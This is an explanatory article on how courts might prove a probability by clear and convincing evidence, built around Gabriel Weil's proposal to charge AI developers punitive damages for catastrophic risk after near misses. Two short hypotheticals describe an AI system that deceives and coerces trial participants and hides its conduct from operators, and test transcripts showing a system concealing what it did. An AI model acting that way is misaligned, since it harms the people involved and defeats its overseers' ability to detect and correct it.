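# Proving a Probability by Clear and Convincing Evidence

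## Why a court might have to prove a risk

A standard of proof is how sure a judge or jury must be before treating a disputed matter as proved. Most disputed matters are events, such as whether a driver ran a red light or whether a company knew about a faulty valve. But a few legal claims depend on how large a risk somebody created, so the disputed matter is a probability.

Under one proposal, a court would make an AI developer pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe that its conduct created, even though no catastrophe followed. Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as a punishment or a deterrent. Most US states require "clear and convincing evidence" before a plaintiff can collect them. So a jury might have to decide whether there is clear and convincing evidence that the chance of a catastrophe was, say, one in a thousand.

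### The three standards

American courts mostly use three standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which judges have explained as being "firmly convinced" of guilt, according to the Congressional Research Service. Clear and convincing evidence lies between the two. Jury instructions often describe it as proof that a claim is "highly probable", and courts tend to reserve it for civil disputes in which more than money is at stake, such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Clermont points out in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that the law could in theory have had a continuum of standards, but courts in practice settled on these three.

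Courts fix no number for the upper two. They are wary even of explaining them in words: Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite rulings against defining reasonable doubt for juries, including one from Illinois, where trial judges have instructions not to try. Researchers have therefore asked the judges directly. Simon and Mahan's *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* describes an early mail survey in which state and federal trial judges translated the phrases into probabilities. McCauliff later asked all federal judges for a figure for each of nine standards, and concluded that the standards confuse the very people who have to apply them. A follow-up to Simon and Mahan's work, *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, gives the answers of 124 trial judges:

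| Standard of proof | Usual wording | Judges' average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | more likely than not | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | highly probable | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | firmly convinced | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread, and the spread is widest for clear and convincing evidence. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the judges would have put that standard between 63% and 84%. Two judges could hear the same witnesses, be equally sure, and still disagree about whether the plaintiff had met it. Judges have also disagreed about reasonable doubt. According to a passage of the appeals court ruling *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), which the legal research service Alexi reproduces, judges in an earlier case put it anywhere from 76% to 95%.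 From here on, 75% will stand for clear and convincing evidence, a round figure near the judges' average with no official legal status.

Why should the percentages differ at all? The usual answer is a rule about the cost of mistakes. A court can go wrong by finding for a plaintiff whose claim is false, at a cost of *a*, or by finding for the defendant when the claim is true, at a cost of *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Finding for the plaintiff then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and finding for the defendant an expected cost of *p* × *b*. The first is smaller than the second whenever

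*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If a false finding for the plaintiff is three times as bad as one for the defendant, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The old maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to what the judges said about reasonable doubt.

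Louis Kaplow sharply criticizes such maxims in *Burden of Proof*, which compares courts with doctors. A sensible doctor considers how likely the disease is, how much treatment helps those who have it and how much it hurts those who don't, rather than starting from a fixed ratio of healthy patients treated to sick patients missed. By the same reasoning, *a* and *b* should depend on the actual consequences of each verdict. In a suit over catastrophic risk, *b* would include the harm from any recklessness encouraged in other companies when a plaintiff wrongly loses. That harm could be enormous, which would push the threshold well below 75%. But courts do not recalculate the threshold for each lawsuit. The standard depends on the type of claim, and a plaintiff who wants punitive damages takes it as given.

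The broader practice of analysing trials with probability theory is called legal probabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces its more ambitious form to Condorcet and Laplace, who studied how a jury's size and voting rules affect the risk of convicting an innocent person. Many philosophers deny that passing a probability threshold is enough for legal proof. Even so, the threshold is the clearest available account of what "how sure" means, and it is the one that makes proving a risk puzzling.

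### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breach of contract, makes people pay for the harm they cause and so gives them a reason to be careful. This incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what the defendant could pay. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion. The developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If it must pay for any harm regardless of how careful it was, it would lose everything it owns in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

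In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts charge AI companies for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe before it happens, in lawsuits over smaller accidents that could easily have gone much worse. Nobody could collect damages after such a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or no working court would be left. The paper drew the line for uninsurable harm at $1 trillion, but Weil said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability policies now top out at around $10 billion.

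*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the worked example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them into taking part, and it hides this from the humans in charge. Participants fall badly ill and sue. The harm is limited, but it reveals that the system was acting against its operators' wishes and concealing this from them. A system with larger aims or more patience might have kept its behaviour hidden until it could do far more damage.

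Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. Suppose also that the fact-finder, meaning the judge or jury that decides disputed facts, determines that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Split among 100 plaintiffs, the punitive damages come to $20 million each, in addition to $100,000 each in compensation, a ratio of 200 to 1. The punitive award is also very sensitive to the estimated risk, since each additional tenth of a percentage point adds $1 billion to the total.

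The $2 billion is meant to make developers expect to pay for the risks they run, so that they weigh those risks before deploying anything. It is unrelated to what the participants lost. For this to work, near misses have to be fairly common. Weil estimates in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if 1,000 near misses occur for every real catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. With only 10 near misses for each catastrophe, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. Weil would also assign more of the damages to accidents whose prevention would have reduced the catastrophic risk too. The law would have to change, since courts now reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and are reluctant to approve such high multiples of compensation.

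Weil explained the near-miss version again in another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, although *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argued for liability in general and left out punitive damages. The near-miss version was also part of the framework he presented at Harvard on 27 February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The original paper is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and Ramakrishnan lists it as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about the foundations and would hold developers liable mainly for negligence, partly because a developer facing ruin can then still gain something by taking more care. But Ramakrishnan also expects that a company would invite punitive damages if it released a dangerous model and pleaded that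 it could not reduce the danger, so the size of the risk could matter in court on either view.

Weil concedes that arriving at a figure like 0.2% would be "a formidable epistemic challenge" for a jury, and he has urged technical researchers to develop better ways of estimating such risks. But he argues that every other policy faces the same problem. A regulator deciding how strict to be must also estimate the danger, and must do so earlier and with less information. By the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and how it failed is evidence about how dangerous it was to deploy.

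That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks liability is uniquely unworkable, but it is less help to the juror. A regulator can generally act on its best estimate, whereas a plaintiff seeking punitive damages usually has to meet a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not". The clinical trial example gives a figure of 0.2% without indicating how sure the fact-finder was of it.

Weil also said in the AXRP interview that juries need not be accurate, so long as their errors do not systematically favor one side, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay on average. But a heightened standard of proof is meant to favor defendants, by accepting more mistakes at plaintiffs' expense. If that protection extends to the size of the risk, awards may be too low on average to guide developers as Weil intends. Whether it does depends on what it means to prove a probability like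 0.2% to a standard like 75%.

### A probability about a probability

The plaintiffs have to show that there was a particular chance of a catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was likely. They can win even though 0.2% is far below 75%, because a person can be very sure of a small chance. Someone who has counted 1,000 tickets in a drum, and knows that exactly one of them wins, can be almost certain that a single draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning.

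A company deploys a particular AI system in particular circumstances only once, so there is no record of a thousand identical deployments in which to count the disasters. On some views, a statement like "the risk was one in a thousand" then expresses how strongly somebody believes that a catastrophe would follow, rather than a hidden fact about the system. But the standard of proof is also a degree of belief, so the fact-finder would have to be 75% sure of a degree of belief. If that belief is the fact-finder's own, it is hard to see what there is to be unsure about.

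Weil's wording of the question avoids the worst of this. He would have the court ask, of the people who trained and deployed the system, "what should they have thought the risk was?" A fact-finder can get that wrong, so it can also be more or less sure of the answer. The accident counts as evidence, but Weil warns against reading too much into it, because in hindsight the chance that this episode would end in something worse is zero, and the developers could not have known that the system would fail the way it did.

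An invented case gives the puzzle some numbers. A company deploys an AI system, the system injures a number of people, and they sue for punitive damages on Weil's theory. Both sides accept that an uninsurable catastrophe would have done $1 trillion of harm. They disagree about how likely it was. The company's experts testify that a failure of this kind could hardly have spread, and the plaintiffs' experts testify that it came from a defect that could have shown itself anywhere. After hearing them all, the fact-finder cannot settle on one figure, and divides its belief like this:

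| Possible value of the risk | Fact-finder's degree of belief |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% |

This table shows a distribution over the risk, which is the fact-finder's degree of belief in each value that the risk may have had. The left column lists those values, which are the possible answers to the question in dispute, and the right column lists the degrees of belief. The beliefs add up to 100% because the example allows no other answers. A real fact-finder would spread its belief over many values in between, and real jurors would not all spread it the same way.

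The fact-finder puts less than 75% of their belief on any single value in the table. The highest value is a thousand times the lowest, and the award under Weil's formula would vary by the same factor.

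## Which parts of a punitive damages claim need heightened proof

Whether the 75% standard applies to a thousandfold disagreement like this one depends on how the jury will use the risk. A jury in a punitive damages case decides whether the defendant behaved badly enough to be liable for punitive damages, which lawyers call entitlement, and then how much the defendant should pay. The risk could matter to either decision. For entitlement, the jury would make a threshold finding about whether the risk was at least as large as the law requires. For the amount, under a formula like Weil's, it would make an amount finding, which is a figure for the risk to use in the calculation. The law can require clear and convincing evidence of the misconduct and leave the amount to ordinary rules, and the wording in some states suggests that it does.

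### Extreme risk in Texas

In Texas, the size of the risk is part of the definition of gross negligence. A plaintiff there can win punitive damages (called exemplary damages in Texas) with clear and convincing evidence of fraud, malice or gross negligence. The statute, which appears in Open Casebook's *Transportation Insurance Co. v. Moriel*, gives gross negligence an objective and a subjective element. Objectively, the conduct must have carried "an extreme degree of risk" when viewed from the defendant's position at the time, judged by the probability and potential severity of harm to others. Subjectively, the defendant must have actually known of the risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to other people's safety.

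Jurors decide these elements together. Under the model jury charge in the State Bar of Texas' *Standards for Recovery of Exemplary Damages*, they answer a single question, which is whether they find by clear and convincing evidence that the harm to the plaintiff resulted from gross negligence. They are told that the standard means "a firm belief or conviction", and they must be unanimous to answer yes. A jury that answers yes has found the risk extreme without having to state how large it was or where "extreme" begins.

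The definition comes from *Transportation Ins. Co. v. Moriel* (Cornyn, 1994), in which a worker was hurt by falling countertops and his employer's insurer took more than two years to pay for some of his tests. A jury awarded him $1,000 in actual damages, $100,000 for mental anguish and $1 million in punitive damages. The Texas Supreme Court found too little evidence of gross negligence and ordered a new trial. It set the threshold for extreme risk well above the one for ordinary carelessness. A later Texas ruling, *Dillard Department Stores, Inc. v. Silva*, restates the rule that extreme risk is "a function of both the magnitude and the probability" of the injury. There must be a "likelihood of serious injury to the plaintiff", so a remote possibility of injury is not enough, and neither is a high probability of minor harm.

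These statements are consistent for most accidents, but they seem to conflict when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster. A large enough magnitude might make up for a low probability if extreme risk is a function of both, but not if serious injury has to be likely.

In 2019, the Texas Supreme Court leaned towards requiring a minimum probability of harm in *Christopher Medina v. Jennifer L. Zuniga*. Medina, a student, had driven to his high school on a Sunday to feed livestock. He sped through the parking lot at up to 24 miles per hour, left the lot without stopping or looking right, and hit a woman who was jogging. He admitted negligence, and the jury also found gross negligence. The court threw out that finding, largely because so few people were around. A security camera had shown five people in view just before Medina arrived, far fewer than on a school day. Justice Brown wrote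 for the court that the driving was risky, but that if it counted as an extreme risk, punitive damages would be available in the most ordinary car accidents.

An expert's statement that a risk was extreme is not enough by itself either. In *Marsillo v. Dunnick* (2024), a rattlesnake had bitten a 13-year-old girl, and the emergency doctor followed the hospital's guidelines, which called for antivenom only once her symptoms reached a certain score. The family's expert swore that waiting created an extreme degree of risk. Hecht's opinion rejected this as a bare conclusion. The expert had not explained his reasoning, had ignored the guidelines, and had not addressed the dangers of the antivenom, which caused adverse reactions in 19 of 42 trial patients. The family lost even though a special statute on emergency care required them to prove gross negligence only by a preponderance of the evidence.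 An expert who called an AI deployment extremely risky would also have to give reasons, including why the developer's own safety procedures were inadequate.

### The argument over statistics

In a case over the death of Carl Rogers, Goodyear disputed whether a plaintiff must put a number on the risk. Rogers had built tires at Goodyear's plant in Tyler, Texas, from 1974 to 2004, and died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Because Goodyear carried workers' compensation insurance, his family could sue only for gross negligence. Their experts testified that asbestos at the plant had raised his risk by as much as 22 times. The background risk is about one in a million, so Goodyear calculated that his chance of getting the disease had been about 1 in 45,000 and argued that a chance that small could not be extreme.

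The Dallas Court of Appeals disagreed in 2017, in an opinion attached to *Petition for Review* (Gunn and Huber, 2018), in which Goodyear's lawyers sought a further appeal. The court held that statistical evidence of probability was "not necessary" and that a jury could infer extreme risk from other facts. The court cited Goodyear's knowledge of the danger since 1972, its order for regular air sampling, its apparent failure to take any samples to protect its Tyler workers until 1983, and the fact that the disease was quickly and certainly fatal. It added that the numbers would support the family anyway. Four of about 3,000 workers at the plant had developed mesothelioma, or 1 in 750. Excluding two who had earlier worked at an asbestos insulation factory, the rate was still 1 in 1,500, thirty times Goodyear's figure. The jury awarded $15 million in punitive damages, which a statutory cap reduced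 to $2.89 million. After a further reduction on appeal, the family received $1.15 million, according to *The Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company v. Vicki Lynn Rogers* (Whitehill, 2017).

Gunn and Huber had two good replies. First, a company's failure to warn people about a risk does not increase the risk, so the court had used evidence of indifference to prove danger. Justice Boyd drew the same distinction in *Tarrant County, Texas v. Roderick Lydell Bonner* (Boyd, 2019), writing that a person can be consciously indifferent to a risk that is less than extreme. Second, according to the study behind the 1 in 750 figure, all the affected workers it counted might have been exposed to asbestos elsewhere. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018) also urged the Texas Supreme Court to take the case, which was still pending when that court decided *Medina* the next year.

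*Medina* weakened the Dallas ruling, which had cited the lower court's decision that Brown's opinion reversed. HPY Law's *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element* (2019) concluded that probability is now a required part of extreme risk. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that plaintiffs must offer statistics. Brown's opinion roughly counts the people nearby but doesn't estimate the chance of hitting a pedestrian. The Dallas court had also relied on an older Texas Supreme Court case, in which a company's failure to monitor workers for benzene or protect them from it counted as evidence of extreme risk. Even Gunn and Huber conceded that statistics may not be necessary, and argued only that a court cannot ignore them once they are in evidence. The Dallas court does not accept whatever a plaintiff offers, however. Mealey's *Texas Court Reverses Gross Negligence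 Asbestos Verdict For Bystander* (2019) reported that in August 2019 the court reversed a verdict that rested on studies from 1970 and a worker's recent realization that he might have been exposed.

Whether statistics are required matters for AI because nobody can count catastrophes per thousand deployments. If they were required, the plaintiffs in the invented case would lose before reaching a jury. If they were not, the plaintiffs could use evidence of how the system failed and what the developer's tests had shown, as long as it bore on the size of the danger and not just on the developer's attitude.

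### Could one in a thousand be extreme?

Courts have often rejected punitive damages for risks larger than one in a thousand. In *Toole v. McClintock*, a federal appeals court applied Alabama law to breast implants that could rupture when a surgeon squeezed them to break up scar tissue. Edmondson (1993), in *Brenda Griffin Toole and J. Michael Toole v. Richmond C. McClintock, Jr*, held that the maker had to know injury was likely or probable, and that a rupture rate slightly below 1% did not qualify. The defence lawyers behind Bexis (2015) collected many more such cases. These are some of them, with Goodyear's added:

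| Harm, and the state whose law applied | How often it occurred | Could a jury award punitive damages? |
|---|---|---|
| Implant rupture during a procedure (Alabama) | just under 1% | No |
| Breast cancer from a hormone drug (Alabama) | 0.42% | No |
| Breast cancer, on the same evidence (Arkansas) | under 0.5% | Yes |
| Injuries from farm machinery (Arkansas) | 16 in 39,000 machines | No |
| Harm from a prescription drug (Texas) | 96 reports in 7 to 9 million prescriptions | No |
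| Mesothelioma at the tire plant (Texas) | 1 in 45,000, or about 1 in 750 | Yes |

Bexis wanted courts to refuse punitive damages for small risks, but admitted that courts had given no definitive answer about how small is too small. The two breast cancer cases had different outcomes on the same figures. The wording also varies by state. Injury must be "likely" or "probable" in Alabama and "highly probable" in New York, while Tennessee requires a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under the Alabama or New York wording, a punitive damages claim based on a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe would almost certainly fail.

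The outcome in Texas is harder to predict. The plaintiffs' best precedent is the Goodyear decision. The risks of death there, 1 in 750 and 1 in 1,500, lie on either side of one in a thousand, and the court thought a reasonable jury could firmly believe that such a risk was extreme. The plaintiffs could also argue that the number of possible victims should count because the statute concerns harm to "others". A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, far more than a careless driver in a parking lot could cause. And the rule against remote possibilities came from cases that put one person, or one person at a time, at risk.

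The words "likelihood of serious injury to the plaintiff" would give the defendant a strong reply. The plaintiffs would also have a harder case than people with a defective implant. If 100,000 people each run a 1% risk of a rupture, about 1,000 will suffer one, so the maker can be practically certain of injuring somebody. But if everyone shares a single one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, by far the most likely result is that nobody is hurt. After *Medina*, a Texas court would probably call the disaster a remote possibility, however many lives were at stake.

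The plaintiffs may not need to win this argument. In Weil's clinical trial example, the system coerced people into taking a risky drug, and a jury could well find that serious injury to them was likely. If the company knew of that danger and carried on, that alone could establish gross negligence. The catastrophic risk would then have no bearing on whether the plaintiffs were entitled to punitive damages, and its size would affect only the amount.

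### Weighing the risk against the cost of avoiding it

Much of the state law in Bexis's survey draws on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. The Restatement (Second) defined recklessness partly by a "high degree of risk". Under the Restatement (Third), a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others, and fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight compared with the magnitude of the risk that the failure shows indifference. Magnitude includes both the severity of the harm and its likelihood. The test sets no fixed probability, and a court need not ask whether harm was likely.

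Suppose that in the invented case a $1 million test would have caught the defect. The fact-finder's three possible values for the risk, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, give expected harms of $10 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The test costs at most a tenth of any of these. A fact-finder who cannot choose between the values could still be nearly certain that the company should have run the test, although it is debatable whether a ratio of 10 to 1 shows indifference. If the only effective precaution was a delay costing $100 million, the lowest value would not justify it, and the disagreement over the risk would matter. In either case, the plaintiff would need to prove that the company knew of the risk.

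This definition suits catastrophic risk much better than "likelihood of serious injury" does, but it binds a court only where the state's law adopts it. It would also favor plaintiffs more in ordinary cases. Looking to the right would have taken Medina about a second, and Brown's opinion gave that no weight.

Legislators could write their own definition for AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk and no standard of proof for the size of that risk. It mainly covers safety plans and disclosure, and only the state's attorney general can sue for its penalties.

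Jurors may also pay less attention to the standard than lawyers do. In *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof* (1985), Kagehiro and Stanton gave mock jurors civil cases under different standards. A stricter standard reliably reduced verdicts for plaintiffs only when it was expressed as a percentage instead of in the usual legal words. Texas jurors hear the standard only in words, though the experiments concerned verdicts in general, not punitive damages.

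### Proving the amount

In California, the amount of punitive damages does not appear to need clear and convincing evidence once the plaintiff has proved the misconduct. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025), the standard jury instruction for individual defendants, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud but gives no standard of proof for the amount. Jurors hear that there is "no fixed formula" and that they should consider how reprehensible the conduct was, its relationship to the plaintiff's harm, and the defendant's finances. The Texas statute has a similar structure, since it applies the heightened standard to the "elements" of exemplary damages, which are the kinds of misconduct.

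Other texts can extend heightened proof to the amount of punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit's *Punitive Damages*, a model instruction for federal courts in several western states, requires the plaintiff to prove that punitive damages should be awarded "and, if so, the amount". The judge fills in either preponderance or clear and convincing evidence, depending on the claim, and that standard applies to both questions. But under the accompanying notes, judges should take their instructions from state law when a case is in federal court only because the parties come from different states. A suit on Weil's theory would usually be a state tort claim, so the instruction might never apply.

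The South Carolina statute's brief wording is ambiguous. The South Carolina Legislature's *Verdicts* gives the plaintiff in any civil action where punitive damages are claimed "the burden of proving such damages by clear and convincing evidence". Proving damages could mean proving that they are deserved, but in everyday legal usage it can also mean proving their amount.

The ambiguity is usually harmless, because there is little to prove about the amount. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001). Cooper had advertised its new pocket tool with photographs of a modified Leatherman. The jury found by clear and convincing evidence that Cooper's conduct met Oregon's test for punitive damages, and then chose an award of $4.5 million, against $50,000 in compensation. The Supreme Court held that appeal judges should decide afresh, without deferring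 to the trial judge, whether such an award is unconstitutionally large. It reasoned that the size of a plaintiff's actual loss is a question of fact, but the level of punitive damages "is not really a 'fact' 'tried' by the jury". It expresses the jury's moral condemnation. A juror can hold that opinion strongly or weakly, but cannot be 75% sure that the amount is correct, because no correct amount exists.

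Weil's formula would change this, because if the award has to equal the risk multiplied by the harm, the jury is making an estimate that can be wrong. In a footnote, the justices left open whether their reasoning would hold if a state let juries award only the exact sum needed for economically optimal deterrence, which is close to what Weil proposes. *Cooper* is therefore a poor reason for exempting the risk from proof altogether. Judges also still have to respect a jury's findings on specific facts, and a figure for the risk would be much more like such a finding than like a judgment about how badly a company behaved.

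California already requires plaintiffs to prove one input to the amount, the defendant's financial condition. The Judicial Council quotes a ruling that places this burden on the plaintiff because jurors cannot choose a sensible punishment without that information. The quoted passage does not extend the clear and convincing standard to that evidence. A court could likewise require proof of the risk by a preponderance, as it would for lost wages or medical bills. The fact-finder would then choose a figure from its distribution without the heightened standard that protects defendants on entitlement.

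Current instructions would limit the use of that figure, whatever the standard of proof. California jurors may consider potential harm to the plaintiff that the defendant knew was "likely to occur", and the Judicial Council's notes illustrate a near miss with someone who fires wildly into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses. That resembles Weil's idea of a lucky escape, but a shot into a crowd is quite likely to hurt somebody, and the instruction concerns harm to the plaintiff. Jurors may treat danger to everyone else as a sign of how reprehensible the conduct was, but the US Supreme Court forbids them to punish a defendant directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. A trillion-dollar catastrophe would fall almost entirely on such people. A state that wanted juries to multiply the risk by the whole harm would have to overcome that objection and write a new rule for the amount,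 which could also set the standard of proof for the risk. If the drafters borrowed the Ninth Circuit's wording, jurors would need clear and convincing evidence of a numerical probability.

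## What a statement of risk asserts

Jurors can be 75% sure of a number only if something makes the number right or wrong. For most past events this is easy, since the traffic light either was red or wasn't. It is less obvious what would make it true that deploying an AI system carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, goes through nine conceptions of probability and concludes that the risk in a single case remains a deeply problematic idea, though a useful one for people who know its pitfalls. Three answers matter most for a court:

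| Meaning of "risk" | "The risk was one in a thousand" is true if |
|---|---|
| Physical chance | the deployment itself had a tendency of that strength to end in catastrophe, whether or not anybody could know it |
| Frequency | one in a thousand similar deployments ends in catastrophe |
| Evidential probability | the available evidence justified that degree of belief that a catastrophe would follow |

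### A physical chance

Dawid compares a physical chance to the tendency of a lump of arsenic to kill whoever eats it, which the lump has even if nobody ever eats it. Treating risk as a physical chance would suit a court well, because people can be unsure of a physical chance just as they can be unsure how biased a coin is. The fact-finder's distribution over the risk would then express uncertainty about an unknown quantity. Anyone who learned the true chance, and nothing else, should adopt it as their degree of belief, a rule that philosophers call the Principal Principle.

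That rule does not tell us how to find the chance, and Dawid notes that theories of chance offer little guidance beyond looking at frequencies. A single deployment may not even have had a chance of catastrophe between zero and one. An AI system is a computer program, so in principle the same inputs and the same random numbers produce the same output. If the behavior of its users and operators was also settled in advance, a catastrophe was either bound to happen or bound not to. None happened, so the chance was zero, and anyone who sued over a near miss would lose. If that behavior was not settled in advance, the chance may have been one in a thousand, but the plaintiffs would have to prove a quantity that no expert can measure.

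### A frequency among similar cases

Frequencies are easier to observe, but they describe groups of events. If a coin has landed heads 30% of the time in a very long run of tosses, most people would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%, because they regard the tosses as repeated trials under identical conditions. AI deployments differ in many ways, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore before applying a group's frequency to a single deployment.

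Dawid illustrates the difficulty with a student called Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from the share of his other exams that he has failed, or from the share of other students who fail statistics. Both estimates are reasonable, but they will usually differ because the first ignores how hard the exam is and the second ignores how able Karl is. This is the reference class problem, in which a single case belongs to many classes with different rates.

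Suppose a regulator had kept records of AI accidents in which somebody was hurt, and the system in the invented case belonged to all of these classes:

| Class of deployments | Deployments | Accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI systems used by businesses | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Systems from this developer | 20,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Systems whose actions no human reviewed | 5,000 | 50 | 1 in 100 |

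The company would cite the first row and the plaintiffs the third, and both would have calculated correctly. Choosing the narrowest class would not resolve the disagreement, because some of this developer's systems had human reviewers and some unreviewed systems came from other developers, so neither of the smaller classes contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes the general form of this problem and states that group rates alone cannot settle which class to use. The court could combine the two conditions, but this developer might have only a handful of unreviewed systems. If the court kept adding details, it would reach a class containing only this deployment, with a rate of either zero or one.

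Lawyers have faced the same problem when arguing about what a defendant could foresee. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a subway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train and injures somebody standing far away. The injury seems very improbable under that description, but it is easy to foresee if the description adds that the passenger was carrying dynamite.

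For an uninsurable catastrophe, every row of the table would show zero, because no AI deployment has caused one. That doesn't prove the risk was zero, since a million mostly harmless systems are weak evidence about a new and more capable one. An expert might instead imagine repeating the deployment a thousand times and ask how many repetitions would end in disaster, but the plaintiffs would have no actual outcomes to count. Dawid finds such imaginary repetitions closer to science fiction than to science, though he accepts that they can help people picture a probability.

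### What the evidence supported

An evidential probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, distinguish it from the probability someone actually had in mind, because people can miscalculate. The relevant figure is the one a reasonable person would have reached from the evidence by shared standards of reasoning. A single deployment can have an evidential probability even if its outcome was settled in advance, and that probability can be one in a thousand even if the developer believed it was one in a million. This sense of probability best fits Weil's question about what the people who deployed a system should have thought.

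The estimate of risk depends on whose evidence the court uses, and from what date. Suppose the developer's safety team put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 before release. The company also had unread test transcripts showing that the system sometimes hid what it was doing, and a competent reader would have raised the estimate to 1 in 1,000. After the accident, investigators found that the defect behind this behavior affected the whole system, which supported a figure of 1 in 100. All three estimates can be correct, because each rests on different evidence. Under Weil's formula they would produce awards of $10 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Experts who seem to disagree about the risk may be estimating it as of different dates, so a judge would have to decide whose evidence to use, and from what date, before the jury could settle on a probability.

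That choice would also decide what the plaintiffs had to prove. If the question is what the developer knew, they need emails, meeting notes and testimony. A juror can be 75% or 95% sure that the safety team believed the risk was a certain figure, as with any other past event. But using the developer's own belief as the measure of the risk would reward companies for not investigating it.

Using everything known at trial avoids that problem but introduces the hindsight that Weil warns against. The developer would pay damages based on discoveries that nobody could have made before release, or would pay nothing because everyone now knows that no catastrophe followed.

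It is better to judge the risk by what the developer should have known, which is consistent with how Texas law judges extreme risk from the defendant's position at the time. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that negligence law already works this way, since a defendant is not liable for an accident that nobody could have foreseen on the evidence then available, but may be liable for the same kind of accident once people understand the danger. The plaintiffs would have to prove what evidence the developer had or should have gathered, and what that evidence supported. Later discoveries could still help them indirectly. If the developer skipped a test that a careful company would have run, the investigators' findings are evidence of what the test would have shown.

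A fact-finder can be unsure of an evidential probability in two ways. It may not know what evidence was within the developer's reach, which is an ordinary question about the past. Or it may know exactly what the evidence was but not how strongly it pointed to catastrophe. That second question may have no exact answer. Dawid observes that nobody has a routine way to calculate how strongly evidence supports a claim. Two careful experts with the same transcripts could give figures that differ by a factor of a thousand. If the evidence justified only a range, the plaintiffs could prove no more than that range.

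### Perry on objective and epistemic risk

Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, used some of these difficulties in 1995 to argue that exposing someone to a risk does not by itself harm them. Handfield and Pisciotta set out his argument before replying to it. Perry distinguishes epistemic risk, which depends on evidence, from objective risk, which doesn't. If an action seemed to carry a 25% risk of injury but its objective risk was zero, Perry thinks most people would say that there had seemed to be a risk but that nobody had really been put at risk, let alone harmed. He concludes that if risk is a harm at all, it must be objective risk.

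Objective risk then faces the reference class problem. Someone playing Russian roulette points the gun at another person, pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. One in six such trigger pulls kills, but none does with the cylinder in exactly that position, so if the world is deterministic, the objective risk on the narrowest description was zero. In practice people use the narrowest class for which they have decent figures, so new knowledge can change the answer. But whether somebody suffered a harm should not depend on how much anyone has since learned. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* also concludes that risk is not a harm, whether understood subjectively or objectively.

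Handfield and Pisciotta accept that risk is not a harm but deny that liability requires harm. They defend David McCarthy's theory that people have a right that others not impose risks on them, and that anyone who violates this right owes compensation. They say epistemic risk is the relevant kind for judging whether an act was wrong, and Perry says the same about judging responsibility. The roulette player could not have known that the chamber was empty, so pulling the trigger would still have been wrong even if physicists later showed that the gun was never going to fire.

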